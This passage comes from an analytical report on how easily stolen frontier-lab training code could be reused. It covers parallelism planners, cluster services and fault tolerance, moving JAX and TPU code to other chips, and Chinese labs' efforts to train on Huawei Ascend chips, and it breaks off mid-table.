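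Such conversions are routine. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) counted them over six months on the AI platform of its developers' company. Engineers changed the layout 1,870 times to resume pre-training, 13,080 times to move a model from one stage of training to another, and 19,844 times to evaluate it. *COPUS* (2026) describes a way to change the plan between two training steps without writing to disk. The software copies the pieces to the servers' ordinary memory, sets up new groups of chips, and loads the pieces in the new layout.

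A laboratory's private checkpoint format could slow a thief down, but the stolen code would normally include the program that reads it.

### Software that makes the plan

Finding a good plan by trial and error is expensive. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried 3,306 plans for Llama models on up to 512 H100s, and nearly half ran out of memory. *AutoParallel* (Wang, Purandare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of these tests at about $469,000.

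Alpa, an early planner from 2022, automated the search for ways to divide JAX programs among chips. It split individual operations by solving an optimisation problem and used a second method to divide the model into pipeline stages. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built AutoParallel for PyTorch. It takes a model written for one GPU and a description of the cluster, lists the valid ways to split every operation, estimates the time for computation and communication, and searches for the fastest combination. It then produces an ordinary PyTorch program.

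In tests on 8 to 128 H100s, training with AutoParallel's plans was faster than with torchtitan's expert-written plans in nine of 14 configurations, by up to 18.3%, and at most 3.6% slower in the other five. The two versions also used different compilation methods, so better plans may not explain the whole gain. In a separate speed test, the planner took between 25 seconds and 4 minutes.

Another of their experiments shows how much slower an old plan can be. They made a plan for texts of 2,048 tokens and reused it for longer ones. At 4,096 tokens, a fresh plan was only 1.6% faster, but the advantage grew to 41.5% at 8,192 tokens and 51.3% at 32,768. The GPUs and the network stayed the same. Reusing a plan after a change of network could lose as much speed or more, but they did not test this.

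AutoParallel would need some work before it could plan for Ascend chips or TPUs. It estimates times by imitating how Nvidia's NCCL selects a communication method, and the researchers calibrated the estimates with measurements from their own cluster. Users can replace the estimator without changing the search. AutoParallel does not plan pipelines, and the code that routes tokens to experts is still written by hand. In the V4-Pro example, pipelines and expert routing are the parts of the plan that depend most on the network.

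*HAPMoE* (2026), from Peking University, Tsinghua University and the company Infinigence AI, presents a planner specifically for mixture-of-experts models on clusters with several kinds of accelerator. The planner sped up training by up to 3.2 times over the methods its developers compared it with. Its plans run directly on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training software. A rival could use this kind of planner to replace a stolen plan's group sizes with little effort, but the planner would not produce a new version of DualPipe or a fused kernel for another chip.

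## How much does training code rely on services inside the lab?

Even with a good parallelism plan, a training run depends on cluster services, which large laboratories often build in-house. The training code calls these services, but their source code is often kept in other repositories, so a stolen copy of the training code may not include it.

### What a run needs from its cluster

| Service | What it does | Copied code without it | Public substitutes |
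|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Assigns machines to a run and starts the program on each | The launch script fails, though the training program may be intact | Slurm, Kubernetes |
| Distributed storage | Holds data and checkpoints where every machine can reach them | File paths lead nowhere | HDFS, Ceph, rented object storage |
| Data loading | Gives each chip its share of the shuffled text | Chips wait for batches that come late or never | PyTorch's data loader |
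| Checkpoint store | Saves the model's state and finds the latest good copy | The run starts, but a crash wipes out all progress | PyTorch's checkpoint library, Orbax |
| Fault detection and restart | Finds the broken machine, replaces it and resumes the run | The run stops at the first failure until someone steps in | Parts of PyTorch and Kubernetes |
| Experiment tracking | Records the loss, settings and speed of every run | Training usually works, but engineers cannot follow it or consult old runs | TensorBoard, MLflow |
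| Build system | Compiles the code with matching versions of its libraries | The code does not compile, or uses the wrong versions | Bazel, Docker |
| Access control | Checks which people and programs may read what | Requests for credentials fail, and so does everything that needs them | Kubernetes permissions |

Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, starts programs on many machines in containers, packages that hold a program together with its libraries.

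How hard a service is to replace depends on how the code calls it. DeepSeek's scheduler, for example, interrupts jobs when other work needs the machines. According to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, DeepSeek's 2024 account of its cluster, every job's code must accept the scheduler's signal, save a checkpoint, report the save to the cluster, and later resume from the checkpoint. On another cluster, the code that saves and loads checkpoints would still be useful, and an engineer would mainly have to rewrite the parts that receive the signal and report the save. Slurm, another scheduler, can also signal a job before stopping it.

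### Code that its owners could not share

The best-known case of dependence on internal services is DistBelief, the system Google built in 2011 to train neural networks across thousands of processor cores. Dean and Monga (2015), in *TensorFlow*, wrote that DistBelief's close ties to Google's internal infrastructure made it "nearly impossible to share research code externally". Google wrote a second system, TensorFlow, and released that in 2015 instead of a cleaned-up DistBelief.

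DeepSeek described a similar problem a decade later, in April 2025, when it explained why it would not release its whole inference engine, the software that runs its finished models. The engine depended on internal tools, including those for managing the cluster, so outsiders would have needed to make large changes to use it. DeepSeek had also modified an old version of vLLM, a public engine, so heavily that it was hard to extend, and it had too few people to maintain a public project. It chose to release reusable parts as separate libraries instead.

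Both cases probably overstate the difficulty for a thief, who needs only one working copy and can delete whatever gets in the way. A company that publishes software wants many strangers to be able to install it and has to answer their questions afterwards. In addition, DeepSeek's statement is about inference, and its only detail about the company's training framework is that the framework relies on PyTorch.

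### Starting again outside Google

In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup*, Tay (2024) describes losing such services all at once. At Google, Tay had used Borg, which schedules jobs, XManager, which launches experiments, and Colossus, a file system that made data available from anywhere in the company. At the start-up Reka, Tay's team rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips from several providers. Some clusters had machines that failed every few hours. Others had storage so slow that attempts to save a checkpoint timed out, and some providers deleted checkpoints by accident.

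Reka built its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and installed its own file system. According to Tay, its models matched Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, then strong models, in less than a year. This is good evidence that a small team can do without a large company's services, at least on clusters of that size. It is weaker evidence about moving code, because Reka started from scratch in PyTorch. Tay thought Google's public codebases were poorly supported outside the company and would have been unpleasant to use there. The team also had years of experience training large models, which a thief's engineers might lack.

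### DeepSeek's file system

DeepSeek published its file system, 3FS, in February 2025. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) lists uses of 3FS for V3 and R1, including preparing and loading training data and saving checkpoints. *Fire-Flyer File System*, the project's description, reports that a cluster of 180 storage servers delivered 6.6 TiB of data per second while training jobs were also using it.

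Code written for 3FS depends on it to different degrees. Ordinary commands to open and read a file work on any shared file system. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* reports that DeepSeek's checkpoint manager uses a special 3FS command that writes many pieces at once, at over 10 GiB per second from each server. An engineer without 3FS would have to replace that command. The data loader may also depend on 3FS in a way that is harder to see. 3FS reads from random places so quickly that programs can skip the usual steps of shuffling data and fetching it in advance. On slower storage, a loader that skips these steps would give correct results but could leave the chips idle.

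Slower storage would matter less for checkpoints. A checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 8 bytes per parameter for the master weights and the optimizer's averages, or 5.4 TB in all. DeepSeek typically saves every five minutes, in the background. For a save to finish in that time, the storage has to accept only 18 GB per second, or about 70 MB per second from each of V3's 256 servers, which an ordinary hard disk can handle. However, reading the checkpoint back at the same rate would add five minutes to every restart.

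A rival could also install 3FS. It needs fast solid-state drives, a network that lets machines write directly into each other's memory, and FoundationDB, a public database. None of these depends on the accelerator. However, versions of 3FS compiled with different releases of the same compiler may not work together, because the releases shuffle lists differently. A cluster therefore has to keep using one shuffling method permanently.

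### How often large runs fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run relied on two internal services, the scheduler MAST and the file system Tectonic, which provided 240 PB of storage on 7,500 servers. Over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 came about once every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three interruptions required significant manual intervention, because software handled the rest.

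*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 figures work out to about 3.8, so individual servers seem to have become more reliable. But clusters have grown faster than reliability has improved. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs.

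Internal services can also cause failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents in three months of training jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. File systems that failed to connect, errors in HDFS (a public file system) and errors in outside services caused just over 4% of them.

### The case that public tools are enough

Many engineers would regard replacing these services as ordinary work, since most have public equivalents. The clearest example is the scheduler, for which Slurm is a public equivalent. Slurm runs on more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Acquires SchedMD to Manage AI Workload*. NVIDIA bought Slurm's developer in December 2025 and has promised to keep Slurm open source and neutral between chip makers. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026)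 describes Slinky, an add-on that brings Slurm's functions to Kubernetes.

Meta trained Llama 1 and 2 on its Research SuperCluster. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* notes that jobs on that cluster run under Slurm, a public scheduler. Meta moved to MAST, a private scheduler, for Llama 3.

ByteDance's systems also contain many public parts. *MegaScale* (2024) describes training on more than 10,000 GPUs with a system that started from Nvidia's Megatron-LM and used a modified Kubernetes and HDFS. At first, setting up the connections between 2,048 GPUs took 1,047 seconds, largely because PyTorch's built-in store for coordinating them handled one request at a time. ByteDance replaced the store with Redis, another public program, which cut the time to 361 seconds. It then reordered the setup so that all the GPUs had to wait for one another less often, which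 brought the time below 5 seconds.

### A test: fault detection and restart

Fault handling is the hardest of these services to replace with downloadable software. *MoFa* (2025) divides it between the training framework, which detects software errors and crashed processes, and the scheduler, which detects broken hardware and network problems. A copied training program therefore contains only part of the fault handling that a run needs.

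ByteDance's newer system, ByteRobust, has about 40,000 lines of code. About 32,000 of those lines are in two programs that run outside the training job, and a thief who took only the training repository would probably not have those programs. ByteRobust runs on Kubernetes but uses an internal scheduler and an internal replacement for Kubernetes's standard database. It collects the loss and other measurements through wandb, a commercial tracking tool that anyone can use.

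When a run fails, ByteRobust looks for a machine with an obvious fault and replaces it with a spare that is already set up. If it finds none, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary. If the job fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the code. As a last resort, it reruns a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines to find the group with the fault. When a run hangs without an error message, it compares what every process is doing. Most healthy machines are at the same point in the program, so it removes the group containing machines that are at a different point, even if most of the group is healthy.

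Figures from Wan and colleagues suggest how much time a rival would lose without the lab's services. ByteDance trained a mixture-of-experts model on 9,600 GPUs for a month and had 125 incidents. A failure with a clear error message usually takes about a minute to notice and 2 to 15 minutes to locate, and restarting takes at least another 10. If the software saves every 30 minutes, the run also loses 15 minutes of work on average. A hang can take 30 minutes to show up, and engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to find the cause of one.

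| Incidents in the month | Number | Approximate loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with a clear error | 72 | 35 minutes | 42 hours |
| Hangs, slowdowns and similar | 22 | 2.5 hours | 55 hours |
| Planned restarts to change code or data | 31 | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

On this rough estimate, the run would lose 102 of 720 hours, or 14%. With ByteRobust, ByteDance lost as little as 3%, though somewhat more on this model than on a simpler one. Without ByteRobust, the month's training would have taken perhaps three or four days longer, which is expensive on 9,600 GPUs but would not stop anyone from training a model.

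Checkpointing gives a similar result. On 16,384 GPUs, the standard method in Megatron-LM, which is public, stopped training for 13 seconds per save, compared with 0.02 seconds for ByteDance's ByteRobust. ByteRobust can save after every step. Doing that with Megatron-LM's method would cut training speed by more than half, but saving every 30 minutes would slow training by less than 1%.

The service would be harder to replace on a different chip. ByteRobust reads the status of each GPU through Nvidia's monitoring software, runs Nvidia's diagnostic program and tests connections with NCCL. Smaller operators depend on Nvidia's tools too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, covers only faults that Nvidia's driver reports with its own error codes. On Ascend, an engineer would have to connect Huawei's tools and learn which of their warnings matter. Comparing processes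 and rerunning jobs on small groups would still work. Wan and colleagues find such methods most valuable on new hardware, whose diagnostic tools are immature. Even Nvidia's diagnostic program caught only 70% of the machines that silently corrupted data.

The size of the cluster matters even more. At Meta's recent interruption rate, a 504-GPU cluster would be interrupted about once a week, and staff could deal with that by hand. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* argues that regular checkpoints can keep failures from holding back much larger runs. But checkpoints don't shorten restarts, and Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes even after much optimisation. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave only 44% of the time for training.

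Meta's solution divides the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. The returning group fetches the current state from neighbouring groups and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. This reduced the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and would raise the productive share to 80%. It also moves much of the fault handling into the training code, including a new routine for summing gradients that can drop and add groups during a run. Someone who stole code of this kind would also get that part of the fault handling, but the summing routine uses the GPUs to transfer data and would need changes for another chip.

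## Can code written for Google's TPUs be used outside Google?

Most code for Google's TPUs contains no TPU instructions, so stolen code may be usable elsewhere even though Google designs its own chips, writes the compiler for them and trains its models in its own data centres. Programmers write the code in JAX, and the XLA compiler then generates the instructions, which it can also do for GPUs. How much of the code is specific to TPUs depends mostly on what programmers had to add by hand.

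### From Python to TPU instructions

Suppose part of a model multiplies a 4,096 × 7,168 matrix X by a 7,168 × 3,072 matrix W, then replaces every negative number in the result with zero. In JAX this takes one line of Python. JAX first traces the code, meaning it runs the Python once with placeholders instead of X and W. The placeholders have shapes and number formats but no values, so JAX records the two operations, a multiplication and a comparison with zero, without carrying them out.

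JAX passes this record to XLA as StableHLO, a form that is the same for all chips. If the chip ran the two operations separately, it would write a 25 MB result to main memory and read it back. XLA merges them so that the chip removes the negative numbers before it writes anything. XLA then produces machine code for a TPU or CUDA kernels for an Nvidia GPU.

When a programmer leaves the communication between chips to XLA, as with `jit`, the compiler uses GSPMD, a method Google published in 2021. If four chips each take 1,024 rows of X and a full copy of W, they don't need to communicate. If they instead divide the 7,168 columns of X and the matching rows of W, each chip gets a partial sum for every number in the result, so XLA inserts an exchange that adds up the partial sums before the comparison with zero.

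Tracing requires XLA to know array shapes in advance, so a batch with longer texts can trigger a new compilation. It also prevents ordinary Python code from branching on values that don't exist yet. But it lets the compiler calculate how much memory a program needs without running it. *AXLearn* (Lee, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple's engineers use this to find out-of-memory errors on an ordinary processor before using any TPUs. Someone porting stolen JAX code could do much of the early debugging in the same way.

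### Where the compiler falls short

Attention is the standard example. The obvious implementation compares every token with every other, so a text of 8,192 tokens produces 67 million scores for each attention head. At 16 bits each, those scores take up 134 MB, and a layer can have dozens of heads. FlashAttention avoids storing all the scores by working through them in blocks and correcting its running totals. This is a different algorithm, and merging neighbouring operations in the obvious implementation will not produce it.

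Programmers therefore write such kernels themselves. For TPUs they use Pallas, an extension of JAX in which they choose the blocks of data and say what to do with each. PyTorch describes a Pallas kernel for attention over texts of different lengths, which a compiler that works with fixed shapes handles badly. Pallas also works on GPUs, but as with any tile language, the best blocks differ between chips. A fast TPU kernel may also use features that GPUs lack.

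AXLearn, Apple's open-source training system, makes code easier to move between chips by keeping these kernels in one place. The rest of the model uses the attention layer the same way on every chip. On TPUs, the layer calls a Pallas kernel named SplashAttention. On Amazon's Trainium, it calls a kernel written with Amazon's own tools, and on GPUs it uses Nvidia's cuDNN, with a Pallas kernel for cases that cuDNN doesn't cover. A short set of rules adapts the other settings. For TPU v5e, for example, about ten lines configure AXLearn to shard the model within each group of chips, copy it across groups, move some intermediate results to the host computer's memory and train in INT8.

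### Measured speeds on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

Apple started AXLearn in PyTorch in late 2021 and soon moved it to JAX and XLA, mainly so that a compiler could handle communication between chips. XLA worked poorly on GPUs at first. By 2025 it had improved enough for Lee and colleagues to compare AXLearn with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and with MaxText, an open-source JAX codebase. Google designed MaxText to train efficiently on TPUs, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU Multislice Overview*. The table gives MFU.

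| Model and chips | Megatron-LM | MaxText | AXLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 256 H100s | 44.9% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, 256 TPU v5p | Does not run | 61.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, 1,024 Trainium2 | Does not run | Does not run | 24.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, 512 H100s | 47.2% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, 512 TPU v5p | Does not run | 64.4% | 68.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, 1,024 Trainium2 | Does not run | Does not run | 25.0% |
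| Qwen3-30B, 512 B200s | 20.2% | Not tested | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, 512 TPU v5p | Does not run | 31.3% | 31.6% |

Moving JAX code to a different chip does not fully explain the fall from 68% on TPUs to 40% on H100s, since Megatron-LM, which Nvidia wrote for its own chips, reached only 47% on the same H100s. Comparing programs on the same chip is more informative. On H100s, AXLearn processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than Megatron-LM on the 70-billion-parameter model, 5% fewer on the mixture-of-experts model, and about 20% more on the small one. Lee and colleagues attribute Megatron-LM's lead on the large model to PyTorch's finer control over the order in which a GPU does its work.

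AXLearn's own developers produced these figures, and they presumably tuned AXLearn better than its competitors. MaxText may therefore be the more useful case, and it did about as well on the H100s. Both systems already had GPU support, so neither result shows how TPU code would perform if simply copied onto a GPU. Apple also reports that getting the most out of each chip takes specialised kernels, expertise and continuing maintenance.

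The code may run on newer chips without using them efficiently. It ran on 1,024 Trainium2 chips, but at about a quarter of their peak rate. Lee and colleagues had no other training system to compare it with, so the figure doesn't show whether the chip, the compiler or the kernels limited the speed.

Apple also had to do without Google's internal services, as Tay's team at Reka did. AXLearn runs on Kubernetes and can save checkpoints to Google's or Amazon's public cloud storage. When Apple replaced its first checkpointing program, model engineers did not have to change their code. With this setup, Apple trained a 150-billion-parameter model on up to 32,768 rented TPUs. MFU was 37.6% at that size, compared with 40.6% on 8,192 TPUs. One hardware failure on the largest cluster set training back 21 minutes. An outside company with good engineers can therefore train on TPUs at very large scale.

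### Pathways

In ordinary JAX, every host (a computer that controls a few TPUs) runs its own copy of the program, and the copies work in step. In 2022, this arrangement could not extend beyond one pod, a group of TPUs with direct links between them, because JAX could exchange data only over those links. Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022), in *Pathways*, present the system that Google built to let a single program control many such groups. It works roughly as follows:

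1. The program asks for virtual devices, such as a block of TPUs with a certain shape, and a resource manager assigns real ones.
2. Pathways compiles each function and adds the transfers needed to bring one function's results to the chips that run the next.
3. A scheduler for each group puts the work in a fixed order. A TPU cannot interrupt a kernel once it has started, so if two chips began two joint computations in opposite orders, each would wait for the other forever.
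4. The hosts prepare later functions while earlier ones are still running. They can do this because XLA already knows the size of every input and output.

Pathways uses one program to control thousands of chips, while ordinary JAX runs many local copies. In tests with four language models of up to 11 billion parameters, the two trained at identical speeds. On 2,048 TPUs, a computation had to last at least 35 milliseconds to hide the overhead of central control, and large models easily meet that condition. Barham and colleagues also trained models with 64 and 136 billion parameters on two separate groups of TPUs, at about 97% of the speed of a single group with the same total number of chips.

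A stolen copy of the Pathways code could not run without PLAQUE, a closed-source Google system that Pathways uses to coordinate the hosts. Barham and colleagues thought that engineers could rebuild the design on Ray, a public framework, and use PyTorch for the work on GPUs, but they never built this version. In their small tests, Ray took about ten times longer per computation than Pathways, though on different hardware, and they expected careful engineering to remove most of the difference.

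A thief might not need Pathways. Pathways can replace JAX's usual back end without any change to the program, and the usual back end should be able to replace Pathways for programs that do not request virtual devices or use other Pathways functions. Runs without Pathways are also no longer limited to one pod, since MaxText can now spread them over several groups of TPUs.

Google also rents out Pathways through Google Cloud. *Introduction to Pathways on Cloud* describes how customers can use the same single-program method that Google uses to train Gemini, its main family of models. Moving ordinary JAX code to Pathways takes some work. Google Cloud's porting guide covers changes to device numbering, checkpointing, data loading and compiler settings, among other things. Moving code off Pathways would probably require changes in the same areas.

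### What is open, rentable and internal

| Part | Who can use it | On GPUs | Published speed on GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX and XLA | Anyone; open source, except XLA's back end for TPUs, which Google distributes only in compiled form | Yes | That of the two systems below |
| MaxText | Anyone; open source | Yes | 39% to 55% MFU on H100s |
| AXLearn | Anyone; open source, from Apple | Yes | 40% to 54% on H100s, 19% on B200s |
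| Pallas | Anyone; open source | Yes, but kernels tuned for TPUs need rewriting | None for TPU kernels |
| Pathways on Cloud | Google Cloud's customers | Google offers it for TPUs | None |
| PLAQUE and Google's internal Pathways | Google | Not as built | None |
| Gemini's training code | Google | Unknown | None |

The last row matters most to a thief, and outsiders know the least about it. If Gemini's code resembles MaxText, most of it would run on GPUs after moderate work. If Google's engineers have replaced large parts of it with Pallas kernels, it would be closer to DeepSeek-V3's code, but tied to the TPU rather than the H800.

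### PyTorch on TPUs

Many laboratories write in PyTorch, and for years their code was hard to move to TPUs. Google's first solution, PyTorch/XLA, dates from 2020. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists its faults: programmers had to mark which parts to compile, compilation was very slow, and PyTorch's normal mode of running one operation at a time did not work. It also required every chip to run exactly the same program, whereas in PyTorch code the first process often does extra work, such as writing logs. In Apple's tests, PyTorch/XLA reached an MFU of 46.7% on the small Llama model and ran out of memory on the large one.

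Google began a replacement, TorchTPU, in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team, and released the code on 20 October 2026. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) explain in *TorchTPU* that it can run operations one at a time or merge them as they arrive, and that merging is 50% to more than 100% faster. For full speed, `torch.compile` records the whole model and TorchTPU translates the record into StableHLO. XLA then compiles the PyTorch code the same way it compiles JAX code.

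In the simplest case, an engineer changes `cuda` to `tpu` and the program runs. Simpson reports that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face do run, but warns that this change alone will not give peak speed. For example, many models have attention heads 64 numbers wide, while current TPUs work best with 128 or 256. An engineer could keep the same total width by replacing 32 heads of 64 with 16 heads of 128, but the result would be a different model that needs training from scratch.

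Few speed figures for TorchTPU are available so far. According to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Google has tested training on up to 8,000 TPUs and reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of up to 52% with Qwen3-8B. Custom kernels still need separate work. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes that TorchTPU can call existing Pallas kernels, so the lowest layer of code remains specific to the TPU.

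TorchTPU makes it easier to move code both to and from TPUs. If a laboratory trains on TPUs through PyTorch, the upper layers of its code also run on GPUs, and on Ascend chips through TorchNPU.

### Who can get TPUs

Until 2026, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud, as Apple and Anthropic did. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Google did not name the buyers, and it still keeps most of its TPUs for its own work and its cloud.

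Distribution has widened quickly since then:

- By late October, Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. A TPU system for a customer's own building comes with its system software and compilers.
- Meta serves AI models in production on TPUs using TorchTPU, as Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports.
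- Oracle plans to offer TPUs in 2027, and Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*, notes that it will be the first rival cloud to do so.
- Crux AI, a venture of Google's parent company and the investment firm Blackstone, aims to rent out 500 megawatts of TPUs in 2027. At the start of December, Meta was close to leasing about 375 of them for five years, though the terms could still change, according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*.

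A Morgan Stanley analyst forecasts that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Google's own needs may take priority over these sales.

All these routes require a contract with Google or one of a few partners. Someone who stole Google's code and rented TPUs from Google Cloud would be running the code in Google's own data centre. TPUs in other companies' buildings make this less of an obstacle, but TPUs still have no large open market like the one for Nvidia GPUs.

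### Is TPU code the hardest to reuse?

The lowest layers of TPU code are the hardest of all to reuse, because only Google and its customers have the chips. Someone with stolen CUDA kernels can look for Nvidia GPUs, which many companies own and rent out, but a Pallas kernel tuned for TPUs can run in far fewer places. The same limit applies to compiled TPU programs, plans that match groups of chips to the axes of a torus, and anything that calls PLAQUE.

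The opposite view is that code written for a compiler is easier to port than hand-written CUDA. This view fits the model definition, the optimizer and the descriptions of how to split arrays. Apple's results support it for GPUs, as does the low failure rate of JAX functions in the test by Mince and colleagues. These upper layers also contain most of the training recipe, so this view is closer to the truth for a thief with Nvidia GPUs.

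For a thief with Ascend chips, reuse depends on whether XLA has a good back end for them. Apple's tests did not include Ascend, and the low MFU on Trainium2 suggests that getting JAX code to run on a newer chip is easier than getting it to run fast. The thief could instead rewrite the model definition in PyTorch and run it through TorchNPU, but would then lose the automatic splitting and have to set up the parallelism again.

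The contrast between the two views also reflects programming style more than the choice of chip. DeepSeek wrote unusually low-level code for Nvidia GPUs, while a plain PyTorch program for the same GPUs can run on a TPU after a small change. A laboratory that writes many Pallas kernels gives up some of JAX's portability, whoever owns the chips.

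## What happened when Chinese labs moved training to Huawei's Ascend chips?

Several Chinese laboratories have tried to train large models on Ascend chips, some with code first written for Nvidia GPUs. They had their own code, the people who wrote it and, in some cases, help from Huawei's engineers. A thief would have only the code, so porting it should take the thief at least as much effort as it took these laboratories at the time. But that minimum falls over the years because each port produces public tools that the next team can use.

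### Huawei's Pangu and DeepSeek's R2

Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend since 2021. It reported an MFU of roughly 30% for a tuned run on about 6,000 chips (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). Pangu's developers work for Huawei and wrote their training code for Ascend. The result therefore shows what the chips can do with suitable software, but gives little indication of how much work it takes to move code from Nvidia GPUs.

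DeepSeek started from code built around Nvidia's chips and software. After its reasoning model R1 succeeded in January 2025, the Chinese authorities encouraged the company to train the successor, R2, on Ascend. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Ascend, even after Huawei sent engineers to its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Ascend for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* lists unstable performance and slower connections between chips among the problems.

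It is unclear from these accounts how much of the trouble came from DeepSeek's code and how much from the chips. If R2's training recipe resembled V3's, the team would also have had to replace FP8, which the Ascend 910 series does not support, while moving everything else. The failure shows that a large run can fail even when the people who wrote the code and the chip's maker work on it together in person.

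DeepSeek did not give up on Ascend for training altogether. In September 2025, Taipei Times (2025) cited a report in The Information that DeepSeek was training some models on Huawei's chips and keeping Nvidia's for its largest and most powerful ones.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Other Chinese companies have announced models trained on domestic hardware. The speech-technology company iFlytek said in January 2024 that it had trained version 3.5 of its Spark model on a cluster built with Huawei. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Ascend. GLM-Image is an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, a hundredth of the number in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. As of June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) listed five models trained on Chinese chips and noted that more laboratories were trying the chips for the earlier phases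 of training.

The largest of these models is LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. It did not name the chip, but it disclosed that each accelerator had less memory than an H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham infers that the chips were Ascend 910Bs or something similar, since the 910C and the 950 have more memory than an H800.

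Cunningham also checked whether the claim was plausible. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and trained on at least 35 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. At an MFU of 30%, and allowing for time lost to failures, 50,000 910B-class chips would take about 33 days. Meituan has not published the actual duration or MFU, but it says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a problem with the loss.

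LongCat is good evidence that engineers can pre-train a very large model without Nvidia GPUs. It is weaker evidence about porting, because Meituan seems to have designed the model around its chips. For example, 135 billion of the parameters are in a table of recurring token patterns, which replaces some computation with memory lookups. Meituan also divided the training work across the cluster in six ways and created an additional method for splitting this table across chips. A thief with code for a different model would have to redesign that model in a similar way or accept a worse fit with the chips.

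### Which chips trained DeepSeek-V4?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support V4, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Huawei did not say which stage of training it meant. Some readers assumed it was pre-training, but as Cunningham points out, "training" also covers later and much cheaper stages.

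*DeepSeek-V4* does not specify which chips did most of V4's pre-training. It mentions both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips, but only as hardware on which DeepSeek tested its new method for exchanging tokens between experts. The training framework builds on V3's, which DeepSeek wrote for Nvidia's H800, and DeepSeek checked its kernels against CUDA versions. Both facts suggest but don't prove that Nvidia GPUs did most of the pre-training.

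The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of Nvidia chips that had been dismantled abroad and brought into China. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia had seen no evidence of this and thought it "far-fetched".

In a leaked conversation with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculates that these could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them to pre-train V4. The chips used for pre-training are best treated as undisclosed, so V4 should not count as a successful move of pre-training to Ascend.

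### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the Ascend 910C

The most detailed account of a training port to Ascend comes from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) describes how the institute post-trained V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of DeepSeek V4, on CloudMatrix384 systems. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that when the Shenzhen government announced the project in June, it said that Huawei was one of the partners and that the cluster had at least 1,000 Huawei chips.

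Post-training changes a model that has already learned language during pre-training. The institute specialised V4 in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. It trained the model further on documents about the subject, then on worked examples. All 1.6 trillion parameters could change, so the team needed most of what a large pre-training run needs.

The team began with an open-source recipe for training V4 on Ascend. The recipe worked but reached an MFU of only 11.67%. After the team's changes, the MFU rose to 34.22%.

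#### Where the time went

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that communication took 40.8 seconds in the baseline, or 52.2% of the total time the chips spent on kernels.

| Reason for the communication | Kernel time | Share of all kernel time |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 19.7 s | 25.2% |
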